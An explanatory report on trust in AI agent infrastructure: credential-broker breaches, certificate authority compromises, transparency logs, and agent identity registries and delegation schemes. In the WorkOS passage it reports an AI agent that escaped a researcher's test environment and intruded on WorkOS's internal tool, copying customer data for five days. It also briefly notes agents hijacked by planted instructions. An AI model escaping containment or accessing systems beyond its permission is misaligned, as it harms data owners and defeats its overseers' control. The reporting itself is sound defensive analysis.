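Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) observes that customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved app, even though their Salesforce data had become only as safe as Salesloft's cloud. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes a similar theft from Klue, a software company, in June 2026.

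Vercel and Railway host other companies' software and store its environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, which often include passwords and API keys. The Vercel break-in began at Context.ai, an AI tool one Vercel employee used, and spread to the employee's Google and Vercel accounts, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*. Railway's attackers got in through the systems that build customers' software. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) believe the attackers wanted keys for AI services to sell to people who train models on other models' output.

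An AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment broke into WorkOS, which provides login systems for other companies' apps and agents, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The most recent case is Voiceflow, a platform where companies build chat and voice agents. Pingoru's *Important Security Incident Notification* (2026) contains Voiceflow's notice of 4 December.

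| Incident | What the company held | How much the intruder took | Time to detection | Who could revoke | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | OAuth tokens for customers' Salesforce, email and other accounts | Tokens affecting possibly more than 700 organisations | Misuse from 8 August, mass revocation on 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce, for all customers at once; Google for email tokens | Salesloft took Drift offline in September |
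| Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026 | Hosting customers' variables, including keys | Variables not marked "sensitive", for a limited subset of customers | Vercel reported it on 19 April | Customers, by replacing their keys | Customers had to replace keys |
| Composio, May 2026 | About 1.7 million connections | 5,042 connections, with 5,241 API keys probably within reach | Disclosed the same day | Composio for most OAuth tokens, users for most API keys | Old keys stopped working and users had to reconnect accounts |
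| Klue, June 2026 | OAuth tokens for Salesforce and other services | Integration credentials, including Salesforce tokens | One day | Klue, which replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning | Klue was still restoring integrations weeks later |
| Railway, October 2026 | Hosting customers' variables, including keys | Variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000 | 6.5 hours | Railway for its own logins and tokens, customers for keys to outside services | Two halts to new builds; every user logged out |
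| WorkOS, October 2026 | Login systems for other companies' apps, plus sales and support records | Sales and support data only | 5 days | WorkOS, for credentials that its internal tool used | WorkOS restricted its internal tools |
| Voiceflow, December 2026 | Customers' agent projects | Project data, possibly including API credentials | Disclosed on 4 December, investigation still open | Customers, whom Voiceflow told to replace or revoke keys | Status page listed one analytics service as affected |

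Detection times varied from hours to well over a week, and the company that lost the tokens was not always the first to notice. Salesforce, which had seen suspicious activity from Klue's integration, alerted Klue a day after the theft. A provider is well placed to notice this because it sees every token in use, while a broker sees only the calls that pass through its systems, and a thief with a copied token can bypass those systems.

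Even a quick central response may come after the damage. Cloudflare (2025), a Drift customer, reconstructed what happened in its own Salesforce account. The intruder first logged in on 12 August, spent several days looking around, and on 17 August copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cancelled the tokens in a mass revocation on 20 August. This protected Cloudflare before it learned, on 23 August, that it was a victim, but it came three days after the theft.

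Thieves can also use stolen access to find credentials for other systems. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. The thieves were probably after such credentials. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the thieves searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys. The theft of a Drift token could therefore do more damage than the token's scope suggested, since a token that only reads support tickets can still expose a key to another system.

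Early estimates of the damage tended to be too low. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised, because the intruder had also used tokens for a separate email integration. Composio revised its estimate in much the same way in two days. A customer told that a breach at its broker affected only one kind of connection would do well to replace the credentials for its other connections too.

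### The missing comparison

These incidents cannot show how risky brokers are, because nobody has counted the brokers that had no breach. Seven known thefts among ten companies would be much more alarming than seven among a thousand. The list is also incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, names another victim, Trigger.dev, and reports that hackers have been harvesting tokens for AI services.

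There is no count of losses from credentials that people keep themselves, either. A company that loses thousands of tokens has to tell its customers, who often publish their own accounts. Someone whose API key leaks from a laptop may never find out. The theft from 400 organisations came to light because a security firm investigated it. Because so little is published about losses outside brokers, comparing the published records would make brokers look worse than they are, though nobody knows by how much.

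The record is more useful for comparing breached companies with each other, since some lost far less than others.

### Where separation limited the loss

Vercel let customers mark variables as sensitive and gave the marked ones stronger protection. VPN Central reports that the company found no evidence of access to marked variables, but that customers had to assume the intruder had the unmarked ones. Those could include database passwords and signing keys, so the stronger protection depended on customers having used the setting. Pipeboard, a Vercel customer, connects AI agents to advertising accounts. Its *Security Update* (2026) says that it replaced credentials across all its systems, including its links to Meta's and Google's advertising services.

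Railway's 1.85% still amounts to about 100,000 workspaces, and separation only partly explains why the figure was not higher. The system that built customers' software used read-only tokens, each limited to a single code repository. But the intruder stole a credential meant only for completing builds, which an internal scheduling system accepted for other purposes. Through that system the intruder read some other customers' variables and obtained a copy of Railway's source code. Cooper and colleagues write that engineers replaced the credential that evening and believed they had contained the problem, unaware that the intruder had the code. The intruder returned by a second route, and Railway did not get them out until the next morning.

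Fast detection probably helped Railway, but it isn't enough on its own. Northflank (2026), another hosting company, got an alert from its security software at 11:43 UTC on 30 October, and its engineers were looking at it a minute later. Just over two hours after that, the company told customers to assume that the intruder had decrypted all their environment variables. Several customers confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. Such keys are easy to resell, which raises an attacker's expected gain.

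WorkOS is the clearest case, because its loss was modest even though its defences were poor. The internal tool the agent reached was open to the internet by mistake, accepted a weak credential meant for developers' own machines, and had no limit on how fast anyone could extract records. The agent first got in on 25 October. Nobody noticed until 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the bulk copying was over.

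The tool drew on sales and support systems, so the agent obtained contact details, account histories, and summaries of calls and support conversations. An outside forensics firm confirmed that the incident had not affected data held elsewhere, and the researcher confirmed deleting what the agent had taken. If the tool had been able to reach customers' tokens, the agent would have had five days to copy them.

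## What certificate authority compromises showed

The thieves who broke into brokers stole existing credentials, but an intruder at an issuer can forge new ones. Identity registries for AI agents will depend on issuers, and the longest record of how issuers fail comes from certificate authorities, which have certified the identities of websites since the 1990s.

### How a browser decides to trust a website

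If the traveller in Leeds opens the airline's website herself, her browser has to confirm that it has reached the airline and not an impostor on the same wifi network.

1. Long before her visit, the airline creates a private key and a matching public key, and asks a certificate authority to vouch for the public one.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the airline's domain name, usually by asking it to publish a random code on the site or in its DNS records. DNS is the internet's directory, which turns names into addresses.
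3. The authority signs a certificate, a small file containing the domain name, the public key and an expiry date.
4. When the traveller visits, the site presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. Her browser follows the chain of signatures upwards. The authority signs everyday certificates with an intermediate key, and vouches for that key with its root key, which it normally keeps offline.
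6. The browser accepts the site if the chain ends at a root in its root store, a list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or operating system.

The browser checks that some authority on the list has vouched for the site, but not that the airline chose that authority. With few exceptions, any authority on the list can sign for any domain. The web is therefore an any-of-n arrangement, with dozens of companies as possible points of failure.

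An authority can also extend trust to another company by signing an intermediate certificate for it, and that company then doesn't need to be on the browser's list. Chrome requires authorities to get its approval first. In 2026 the Japanese authority SECOM reported that it had extended trust to two authorities run by another company without that approval.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it issued website certificates, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for Dutch government services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), is unusually detailed.

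The intruder entered DigiNotar's network through public web servers on 17 June 2011. DigiNotar had divided the network into 24 segments and kept the signing servers in a secure room, on a segment with no direct connection to the internet. But the firewall rules contained many exceptions, and the intruder tunnelled from one machine to the next, reaching the signing servers on 1 July. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

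The signing keys were in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. Once staff had activated a key with a smartcard, the module would use it to sign whatever the servers sent, so the intruder didn't need to copy it. The servers signed some routine lists automatically, which suggests that staff left several keys active. The authority for shop card payments may not have been misused, because its smartcard reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

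Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates, but they could not be sure that they had found them all, because the logs were on the same servers as the signing software and the intruder had tampered with them. As a result, nobody could safely rely on any certificate those servers had issued, including the genuine ones.

DigiNotar's staff discovered the problem on 19 July, when an automatic check they had repaired flagged certificates that were missing from the company's records. They revoked the false certificates they could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month thought they had contained the break-in. They did not tell the public, and they had missed a certificate that covered every google.com address.

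In August, attackers used that certificate to pose as Google to people in Iran, which let them read traffic and collect passwords. Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid, and those checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some old browsers never ran the check.

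Most of the victims had probably never heard of DigiNotar. The attack became public because Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites. On 28 August a Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum, 40 days after DigiNotar had found the first false certificates.

On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and put its own director in charge. It could not revoke the certificates immediately because ministries, notaries and court officers used them every day. DigiNotar's government certificates stayed valid until 28 September, and the tax administration kept some DigiNotar certificates, with extra security measures, even after a mass revocation on 1 November. A court had already declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

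### Could an authority be too large to remove?

Comodo, one of the largest authorities, had survived a similar attack that March. According to ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, the attacker took over the account of a partner that checked applicants on Comodo's behalf and used it to obtain nine false certificates. Browser makers blocked the certificates but kept Comodo on their lists.

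This leniency has two explanations. Comodo knew exactly which certificates were false and disclosed them within days, while DigiNotar could never produce a full list. But Comodo also had far more customers, and removing it would have broken their websites.

Symantec was a better test of whether size protects an authority. It had bought the Verisign certificate business that Szabo complained about, and in early 2015 it accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates. In March 2017 Google's engineers wrote that Symantec and its partners had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years without proper checks. Symantec disputed this and put the number at 127. Google and Mozilla decided to remove it anyway, but in stages, and Chrome did not reject the last of the old certificates until October 2018. Meanwhile, Symantec sold the business to another authority, DigiCert, which replaced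 customers' certificates. Mozilla still postponed its final step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had not switched.

Browser makers stopped trusting Symantec despite its size, but its size delayed this by 19 months. Such a delay is tolerable when an authority has been careless. If a thief had copied Symantec's root key, browser makers would have had to choose between breaking a large part of the web overnight and leaving everyone exposed. No authority of that size is known to have had its root key stolen, so nobody knows which they would have chosen.

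An issuer for AI agents could reach this size quickly. If Meta vouched for every Muse agent with one key, a shop that stopped accepting the key would turn away the agents of 10 million people. Meta could reduce the problem by using many intermediate keys, each for a small share of its users, so that shops could reject one key without rejecting the rest.

### Certificate Transparency

The main technical response to DigiNotar was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that engineers at Google designed. It works as follows:

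1. **Submission.** Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version to several logs, which independent organisations run.
2. **Signed timestamp.** Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. The authority includes these promises in the finished certificate, and the browser looks for them.
3. **Hash tree.** The log computes a hash of each certificate, which serves as a short fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left at the top, which it signs. Changing any certificate would change the top hash.
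4. **Inclusion proof.** The log can prove that it contains a certificate without sending the whole tree. In a log of eight certificates, someone checking the third needs only three other hashes: that of the fourth certificate, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. From these they can recompute the top hash and compare it with the signed one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30.
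5. **Consistency proof.** A similar set of hashes proves that yesterday's tree is the beginning of today's, which means the log has added entries without changing or deleting old ones.
6. **Monitoring.** Anyone can download the entries and look for certificates that a domain's owner did not request.

Browsers mostly check the timestamps and leave the proofs to others, since asking a log about every site would slow down browsing and reveal to the log's operator which sites each user visits. A dishonest operator could therefore leave out a certificate it had promised to add, or show one tree to a browser maker and another to a monitor. Each of them would see consistent proofs, and they would discover the fraud only by comparing top hashes. Browsers reduce this risk by requiring timestamps from at least two logs. To keep a false certificate secret, an attacker needs to control an authority and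 two logs, which is much harder than controlling one authority.

If browsers had required certificates to be logged in 2011, they would have rejected the attackers' google.com certificate unless it was logged, in which case Google could have seen it within about a day. But a logged certificate still works until someone notices it and gets it blocked.

### The 1.1.1.1 certificates

A case from September 2025 shows how long that can take. The internet company Cloudflare runs a DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said that someone had entered the wrong address while it was testing its systems, and that it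 had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys had been destroyed, but it found no evidence of misuse.

Cloudflare missed the certificates, although Fina had put them in the public logs and few organisations were better placed to notice them. Cloudflare runs its own logs and a service that alerts customers to certificates they did not order, but the service did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare had also not switched the alerts on for all its own domains, because it received too many to review by hand.

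Outsiders noticed the certificates instead, and one posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported them through Cloudflare's programme for security flaws, but staff misjudged both reports. The company became aware of the problem on 3 September through a message to a public mailing list, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Fina had revoked some of the twelve certificates within minutes of issuing them, but one had been valid for over three months.

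Microsoft, the only major software maker with Fina on its list of trusted authorities, told Cloudflare that it had blocked the certificates about nine hours after hearing of them. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla had never trusted Fina by default.

The logs worked, but someone other than the owner was monitoring them. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky because most DNS software accepts unlogged certificates, so an attacker in Fina's position could have kept its certificates out of the logs.

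### Failures in 2026

A certificate authority's private key should be a random number more than a hundred digits long. In April 2025 the Indian authority eMudhra created eight intermediate keys that were all below 256, and one of them was 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, describes recovering all eight on a laptop in under a second by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until the result matched the public key. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reports that the company blamed an error in a script and found no evidence of misuse.

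Forging a certificate didn't require breaking into eMudhra, so the company had no intrusion to detect. For about a year and a half, anyone could have forged a certificate for any website. Sectigo, formerly Comodo, had vouched for the same eight keys, so software that removed eMudhra's root but kept Sectigo's would still have accepted the forgeries.

A researcher reported the keys on 17 October 2026. Jackson explains in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla blocked them in Firefox within three hours, without users having to update or restart it. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the flaw, records that Chrome also blocked them that day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. Users of the main browsers had probably been safe before then, because those browsers require certificates to be logged and no website certificate signed with the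 weak keys had appeared in the logs.

Other software had much less protection. Helme points out that programs written in common languages such as Python, Java and Go generally do not check the logs or whether an authority has revoked a certificate. They rely on a list of authorities stored on the machine, so they stay exposed until someone updates it. Many AI agents run on such software. An agent that books through an ordinary browser gets the browser's protection, but one that contacts the airline directly from a Python program may get none of it.

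Attackers, or at least curious people, tried the keys. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) gives that total for a single week. Some of the attempts could have been researchers' tests.

The response also had drawbacks. Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the list that many other programs copy, and Mozilla's public case file, *eMudhra*, links to reports that two Indian government websites would not load. On 22 October eMudhra said it would stop selling website certificates, which made up about 1% of its revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). Greig (2026) notes in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that eMudhra was one of the few Indian root authorities that the major browsers trusted.

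A few weeks earlier, attackers had obtained false certificates without any authority making a mistake. They took control of the DNS records for the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and used them to pass the domain check for names belonging to Google and other organisations. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports 32 certificates, issued between 22 and 27 September 2026. For each national domain, the attackers got most of the certificates within about 90 minutes.

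The authorities had done the check correctly, but it relied on records that the attackers controlled. The organisations that run national domains are therefore trusted third parties too, although no browser lists them. Google searched the logs, found more organisations that the attacks might have affected, and extended its blocks in Chrome.

### What issuers for agents could copy

The first lesson is to limit what each issuer may sign. Certificates can already carry such limits, and browsers can impose them. In 2014, after an Indian government authority issued false certificates for Google's domains, Google changed Chrome to accept that authority's certificates only for a short list of Indian domains. If each of the 100 issuers in the earlier example could sign only for its own customers' agents, a breach at one would affect about 1% of agents instead of all of them.

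For this to work, the airline has to know which issuer acts for which operator. Operators could publish this in their DNS records, but hijackers like those of September 2026 could change the records. A central directory would be harder to hijack, but everyone would rely on it. It would still be much less dangerous than a universal issuer, because it would hold no secret keys and could record every change in a public log.

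Logging transfers well to agents, provided that airlines and shops refuse unlogged certificates from the start. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* explains that browsers impose the web's logging rule, which is not part of the industry's common standard, so an unlogged certificate can still work elsewhere, such as on a mail server. Someone also has to read the logs, and since the traveller won't, the job would fall to her agent's operator. Cloudflare's experience suggests that even a competent operator needs alerts it can keep up with.

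Short certificate lifetimes give only limited protection. Since March 2026, new website certificates can last at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days by March 2029. Under the 47-day limit, DigiNotar's false Google certificate of 10 July 2011 would have expired on 26 August, two days before the forum post but after most of the damage. An agent's certificate could last only an hour, since software can renew it automatically, but the agent would then stop working soon after its issuer went down. Short lifetimes do not stop an attacker who controls the issuer's key, because the attacker can keep signing new certificates.

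Somebody other than the issuer must be able to remove it, because the issuer may keep quiet about a problem, as DigiNotar did for 40 days, or not know it has one, as happened at eMudhra. The party that removes an issuer also needs a fast way to tell everyone who relies on it. Browser makers have one, but for software like the Python programs above, removal may not be complete until the slowest administrator installs an update.

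### Browser makers as enforcers

Browser makers forced most of these reforms on certificate authorities by making them a condition of staying in the root store. An authority outside the main root stores has few customers because major browsers don't trust its certificates by default. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* says that an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it. Google applied this test in 2025 to drop Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. From September 2027, according to DigiCert, Chrome will also limit each authority to two active roots for website certificates.

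On the web, many companies hold the keys, but only Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft set the rules. They don't need anyone's private keys to set them, so a thief who broke into Mozilla's root programme would not find keys there for impersonating a bank. The thief might be able to add a false authority to its list of trusted authorities, but the list is public, so others would have a chance to notice.

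The arrangement still gives these companies a great deal of power. Google runs a certificate authority while deciding which competing authorities Chrome accepts. After eMudhra's exit, India has an even smaller part in the system. Agents have no equivalent of the browser makers yet. The companies best placed to fill that role make popular agents or run large shopping sites, and they have a stronger commercial interest than browser makers in whom they exclude.

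### Where the comparison fails

A certificate proves identity, which is usually enough for someone visiting an airline's website, because she only wants to be sure the site is the airline's. The airline needs to know more when a traveller's agent tries to book a flight. A valid certificate can show that a known company operates the agent, but not that the traveller asked for a flight to Lisbon or set a limit of £250. An agent hijacked by planted instructions would still present a genuine certificate, and no log would show anything wrong.

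Public logs are also poorly suited to recording agents' permissions. A website's name is already public, so publishing its certificate reveals little. A log of who had authorised which agent to do what would reveal people's travel plans, banks and doctors. Hashing the entries would hide some of this, but it would also stop outsiders from finding false entries by reading the log, which is how they caught the problem with 1.1.1.1. Only the user knows which permissions she granted, so she or software acting for her would have to check the entries.

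## Identity registries and identity providers for agents

An airline can use an identity registry to find out which agent it is dealing with, and sometimes who is accountable if a booking goes wrong. To show that the traveller asked for the flight, the airline also needs a record of the traveller's delegation to the agent.

### The life of a registry entry

Suppose the company that runs her agent enters it in a registry that airlines consult. The entry goes through six stages, each of which can fail differently.

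1. At enrolment, the company applies for an entry. A fraudster may apply in the company's name, or enrol thousands of agents so that blocking one of them achieves nothing.
2. The registry then checks who is responsible for the agent. If it checks only an email address, the airline may find nobody to pursue over a fraudulent booking.
3. The registry publishes the agent's public key and a description of its abilities. An intruder who swaps the key for their own can sign requests as the agent.
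4. The airline looks the agent up. If every business asks the registry every time, its operator acquires a log of everywhere the traveller's agent has been.
5. The company updates the entry, perhaps because someone has stolen its key. An airline with an old copy will go on accepting the stolen key.
6. The registry removes an agent that has misbehaved. A mistaken or malicious removal can shut out an honest agent everywhere at once.

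Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. An airline that checks with the registry before every booking never relies on a stale key, but it gives the registry a complete log and can't sell to agents when the registry is down.

### Five designs

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs with different purposes. The MCP Registry lists MCP servers, which are programs that give agents tools, such as a way to send email, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A2A, a protocol from Google that agents use to talk to each other, uses agent cards, which are files on each agent's own website that describe what the agent can do. AGNTCY's directory spreads signed records over many machines so that people can search for agents by skill. Microsoft Entra Agent ID lets an organisation manage its own agents alongside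 its staff accounts. The NANDA index holds very short signed records that point to fuller descriptions kept elsewhere.

The table gives the position in 2025 for A2A, AGNTCY and NANDA, and in 2026 for the other two.

| Design | Who may add an entry | Who may remove it | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Anyone, under a GitHub account or web domain they have shown they control | Maintainers, who mark it "deleted" but usually leave it readable | Marketplaces carry on with their last copy |
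| A2A agent cards | Whoever controls the agent's website | The same party | Only that website's card disappears |
| AGNTCY directory | Publishers, who sign their records | Each machine's operator, for its own copy | Other machines can supply an identical copy |
| Entra Agent ID | The organisation's administrators, and Microsoft's agent-building tools automatically | The organisation's administrators | Existing tokens work until they expire, but agents probably can't get new ones |
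| NANDA index | Participating registries sign the short record, and the agent's operator hosts the description | Issuers can revoke the credentials in the description | Stored copies work until they expire |

The MCP Registry has centralised its rules more than its servers. A working group within the Model Context Protocol project owns both the service and the specification for other registries. But Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* gives no guarantee of uptime or data durability, and says marketplaces should download a copy about once an hour. If the maintainers remove a malicious server at 10:05, a marketplace that updated at 10:00 may offer it until 11:00. However, the copies let marketplaces keep working if the central registry goes down, and that registry receives their bulk downloads instead of each user's searches.

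The registry's removal rules are also lenient. The Model Context Protocol moderation policy covers malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. According to the policy, users should assume little or no moderation. Marketplaces decide whether to drop an entry marked "deleted", and publishers can appeal on GitHub. Under a design note in a copy of the registry's code on GitCode, publishers could also change the status of their own entries and reverse those changes.

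With agent cards, no central party can remove an agent, but anyone who takes over the website hosting a card can replace it. In 2025 the standard card had no signature of its own to reveal the change. AGNTCY's records are harder to alter because each record's address is a hash of its contents, so changing a record changes its address. NANDA's design goals, which are not measurements from a busy system, include credentials that often last less than five minutes, revocation within a second, and a private lookup route that helps hide who is asking.

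Singh and colleagues expect decentralised designs to last longer, because a central registry can fail or lock customers in. Several of them work on AGNTCY or NANDA, so they are not neutral judges. They also had too little documentation to assess Entra Agent ID, which has since gained users. The security firm Silverfort reports in *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) that just over half of the customers it examined had agent identities in Entra, and almost half of those had more than 100. Companies that buy identity security products may not be typical. Entra helps a company control its own agents, but it does little to help an airline judge an agent that belongs to someone it doesn't know.

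### Checking who enrols

A registry can keep out false entries by admitting very few. GitHub's list of MCP servers had 57 entries, all from established providers, when the security firm UpGuard counted them. Smithery, an open marketplace, had more than 3,500 servers, and only 8% of a sample of 847 carried its badge for verified vendors.

The official MCP Registry lies between these. Anyone can publish to it, but each name must match a GitHub account or domain that the publisher controls, according to Model Context Protocol documentation. A flaw reported in May 2026 shows how such a check can fail. Publishers who logged in through GitHub presented a token that did not specify which registry it was for. The operator of a malicious registry could therefore reuse a publisher's token at another registry and publish under the victim's name, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-44428*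 (2026) rates the flaw as low in severity.

The other flaw was that the registry's ownership check failed open. Before listing certain packaged programs, the registry asked the service that hosted them whether the publisher owned them. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* records that if the service replied that it was receiving too many requests, the registry skipped the check, so a publisher could claim someone else's program. An attacker could have exploited this by waiting until the service was busy.

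Neither of those flaws is known to have led to an attack, but one did take place in September 2025 on npm, a site that distributes software packages. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) describes postmark-mcp, a program that let agents send email and secretly sent a blind copy of every message to another address. Checking who had published the program would not have revealed this. The MCP Registry leaves it to sites like npm and the marketplaces to examine code.

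### Making false identities expensive

If a fraudster can enrol 10,000 agents for free, blocking them one at a time is impractical. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes tying each identity to a physical device. The proposal is a draft, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The May 2026 version had an expiry date of 24 November.

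Drake's structure copies the system for domain names. A governance authority would set the rules, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would enrol agents and sign their tokens. Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that software can't copy out and a certificate from the manufacturer. An agent on such a computer would enrol like this:

1. The agent sends the chip's certificate to a registrar.
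2. The registrar checks that a recognised manufacturer signed it.
3. The registrar computes a hash of the chip's public key and asks the registry operator whether any agent has already used that chip.
4. If none has, the registrar sends a secret that only that chip can decrypt.
5. The agent returns the decrypted secret, and the registrar creates the identity.

Each device can only ever support one identity in a given registry. USB security keys count as devices, so at a hypothetical price of $30 each, the keys for 10,000 false agents would cost $300,000. A fraudster couldn't reuse those keys in that registry after businesses had blocked the agents. Agents without suitable hardware can still enrol at the lowest trust level. Drake suggests a starting limit of 20 such enrolments an hour from each internet address, which allows 480 a day.

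Criminals may not have to buy the hardware, though, because someone who controls 10,000 infected computers can use their chips. Drake treats malware on a legitimate machine as a problem for other systems. The rule of one identity per device also applies separately in each registry. Any organisation with a web domain may run its own registry, and a dishonest one could issue many identities for one chip. These are the only registries for now, because the shared one can't open until a governance authority exists. Businesses would then have to decide which registries to accept, much as browser makers do with certificate authorities.

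The hardware rule also works poorly for consumer agents. Muse runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud, and a virtual machine's security chip is usually simulated. Drake gives simulated chips a lower trust level because whoever runs the machines can create as many as they like. Using the real chip in each server wouldn't help much, since a server hosting a thousand agents could use its chip to verify only one of them.

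An identity in this scheme doesn't necessarily lead to anyone responsible for the agent. A contact address for a human operator is optional, so the airline might have a permanent record of an agent that cheated it but no one to seek payment from. Drake expects separate reputation services to deal with bad behaviour. Registrars can't shut down an agent's identity on suspicion of fraud, because that decision belongs to the governance authority. This protects honest agents from wrongful removal, but until the authority acts, each airline has to block a dishonest agent itself.

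Drake wants to stop registrars from watching what agents do, and would require them to delete most records of the tokens they issue within 24 hours. But each token has to name the business it is for and should last about five minutes, so the registrar would still see which businesses an agent was visiting in real time. Drake also argues that agents don't need the anonymity that people have, but this overlooks agents that work for one person. If the traveller's agent shows every shop the same permanent identifier, the shops can link her purchases. The draft includes a way for an agent to prove its trust level without revealing its identifier, but shops would have to accept it.

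Drake acknowledges that the shared registry would still be partly centralised, because it needs a single index of used chips, a single list of accepted manufacturers and a single holder of backup copies. The working version, run by Drake's company 1id.com, had just over 20 test identities in May 2026, so there is little practical experience with it.

### Proving that the user asked

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, address the question of whether the traveller asked for the flight. They start from OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". In this system an identity provider, such as Google, checks a user's login and tells other services who she is. Their scheme uses three tokens:

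- The user's ID token identifies the traveller. Her identity provider signs it, so the airline has to trust the provider to check logins properly and guard its signing key.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The traveller registers the agent with her provider, or the company that makes it does so for her. The airline relies on the provider for the registration and on whoever described the agent for the truth of the description.
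- The delegation token records that this traveller has authorised this agent, for what purpose and until when. She signs it herself, and it refers to the other two tokens so that nobody can attach it to a different agent. The airline has to trust that nobody else can use her signing key.

If the delegation token includes the traveller's £250 limit, the airline itself can refuse to sell her agent a £900 ticket. Even if a malicious email fools the agent, it can't raise the limit as long as it can't use her key.

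In practice, all three kinds of trust could easily come to depend on one company. Few people manage their own signing keys, so the agent's maker might well hold the user's key. If the maker is also the identity provider, as Google could be, it would vouch for the user, the agent and the delegation. Even if the traveller kept her own signing key, an airline that relied on the provider for her public key would accept a false one if the provider sent it.

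South and colleagues also discuss verifiable credentials, signed statements that users keep and show directly to whoever needs them. The airline could then check the traveller's claims without always going through one provider, which could otherwise log her dealings with many businesses. But developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already handles well, including revocation, so South and colleagues favour combining the two.

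Little of this is in general use. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format recorded a chain of delegation that others could verify cryptographically. In a simpler method that already exists, the authorisation server issues a token that names the user and the agent separately. The airline can then tell who is acting for whom, but it relies on the server's statement instead of the user's signature. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that an agent delegating work can never pass on more access than it has, and that the service at the end of the chain must check every link.

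### The stolen Microsoft key

Anyone with a copy of an identity provider's signing key can log in as other people without their passwords. Attackers did this with a Microsoft key in May and June 2023. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, attributes the attack to Storm-0558, a group linked to the Chinese government. The group read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

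Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It should not have worked for the business and government accounts on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, but it did because of a flaw in how the service checked tokens. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them altogether after the process was linked to a major outage. The effort to avoid another central outage therefore left the system exposed to the misuse of a stolen key. If the thieves already had the key by March 2021, regular replacement would have made it useless two years before the attack.

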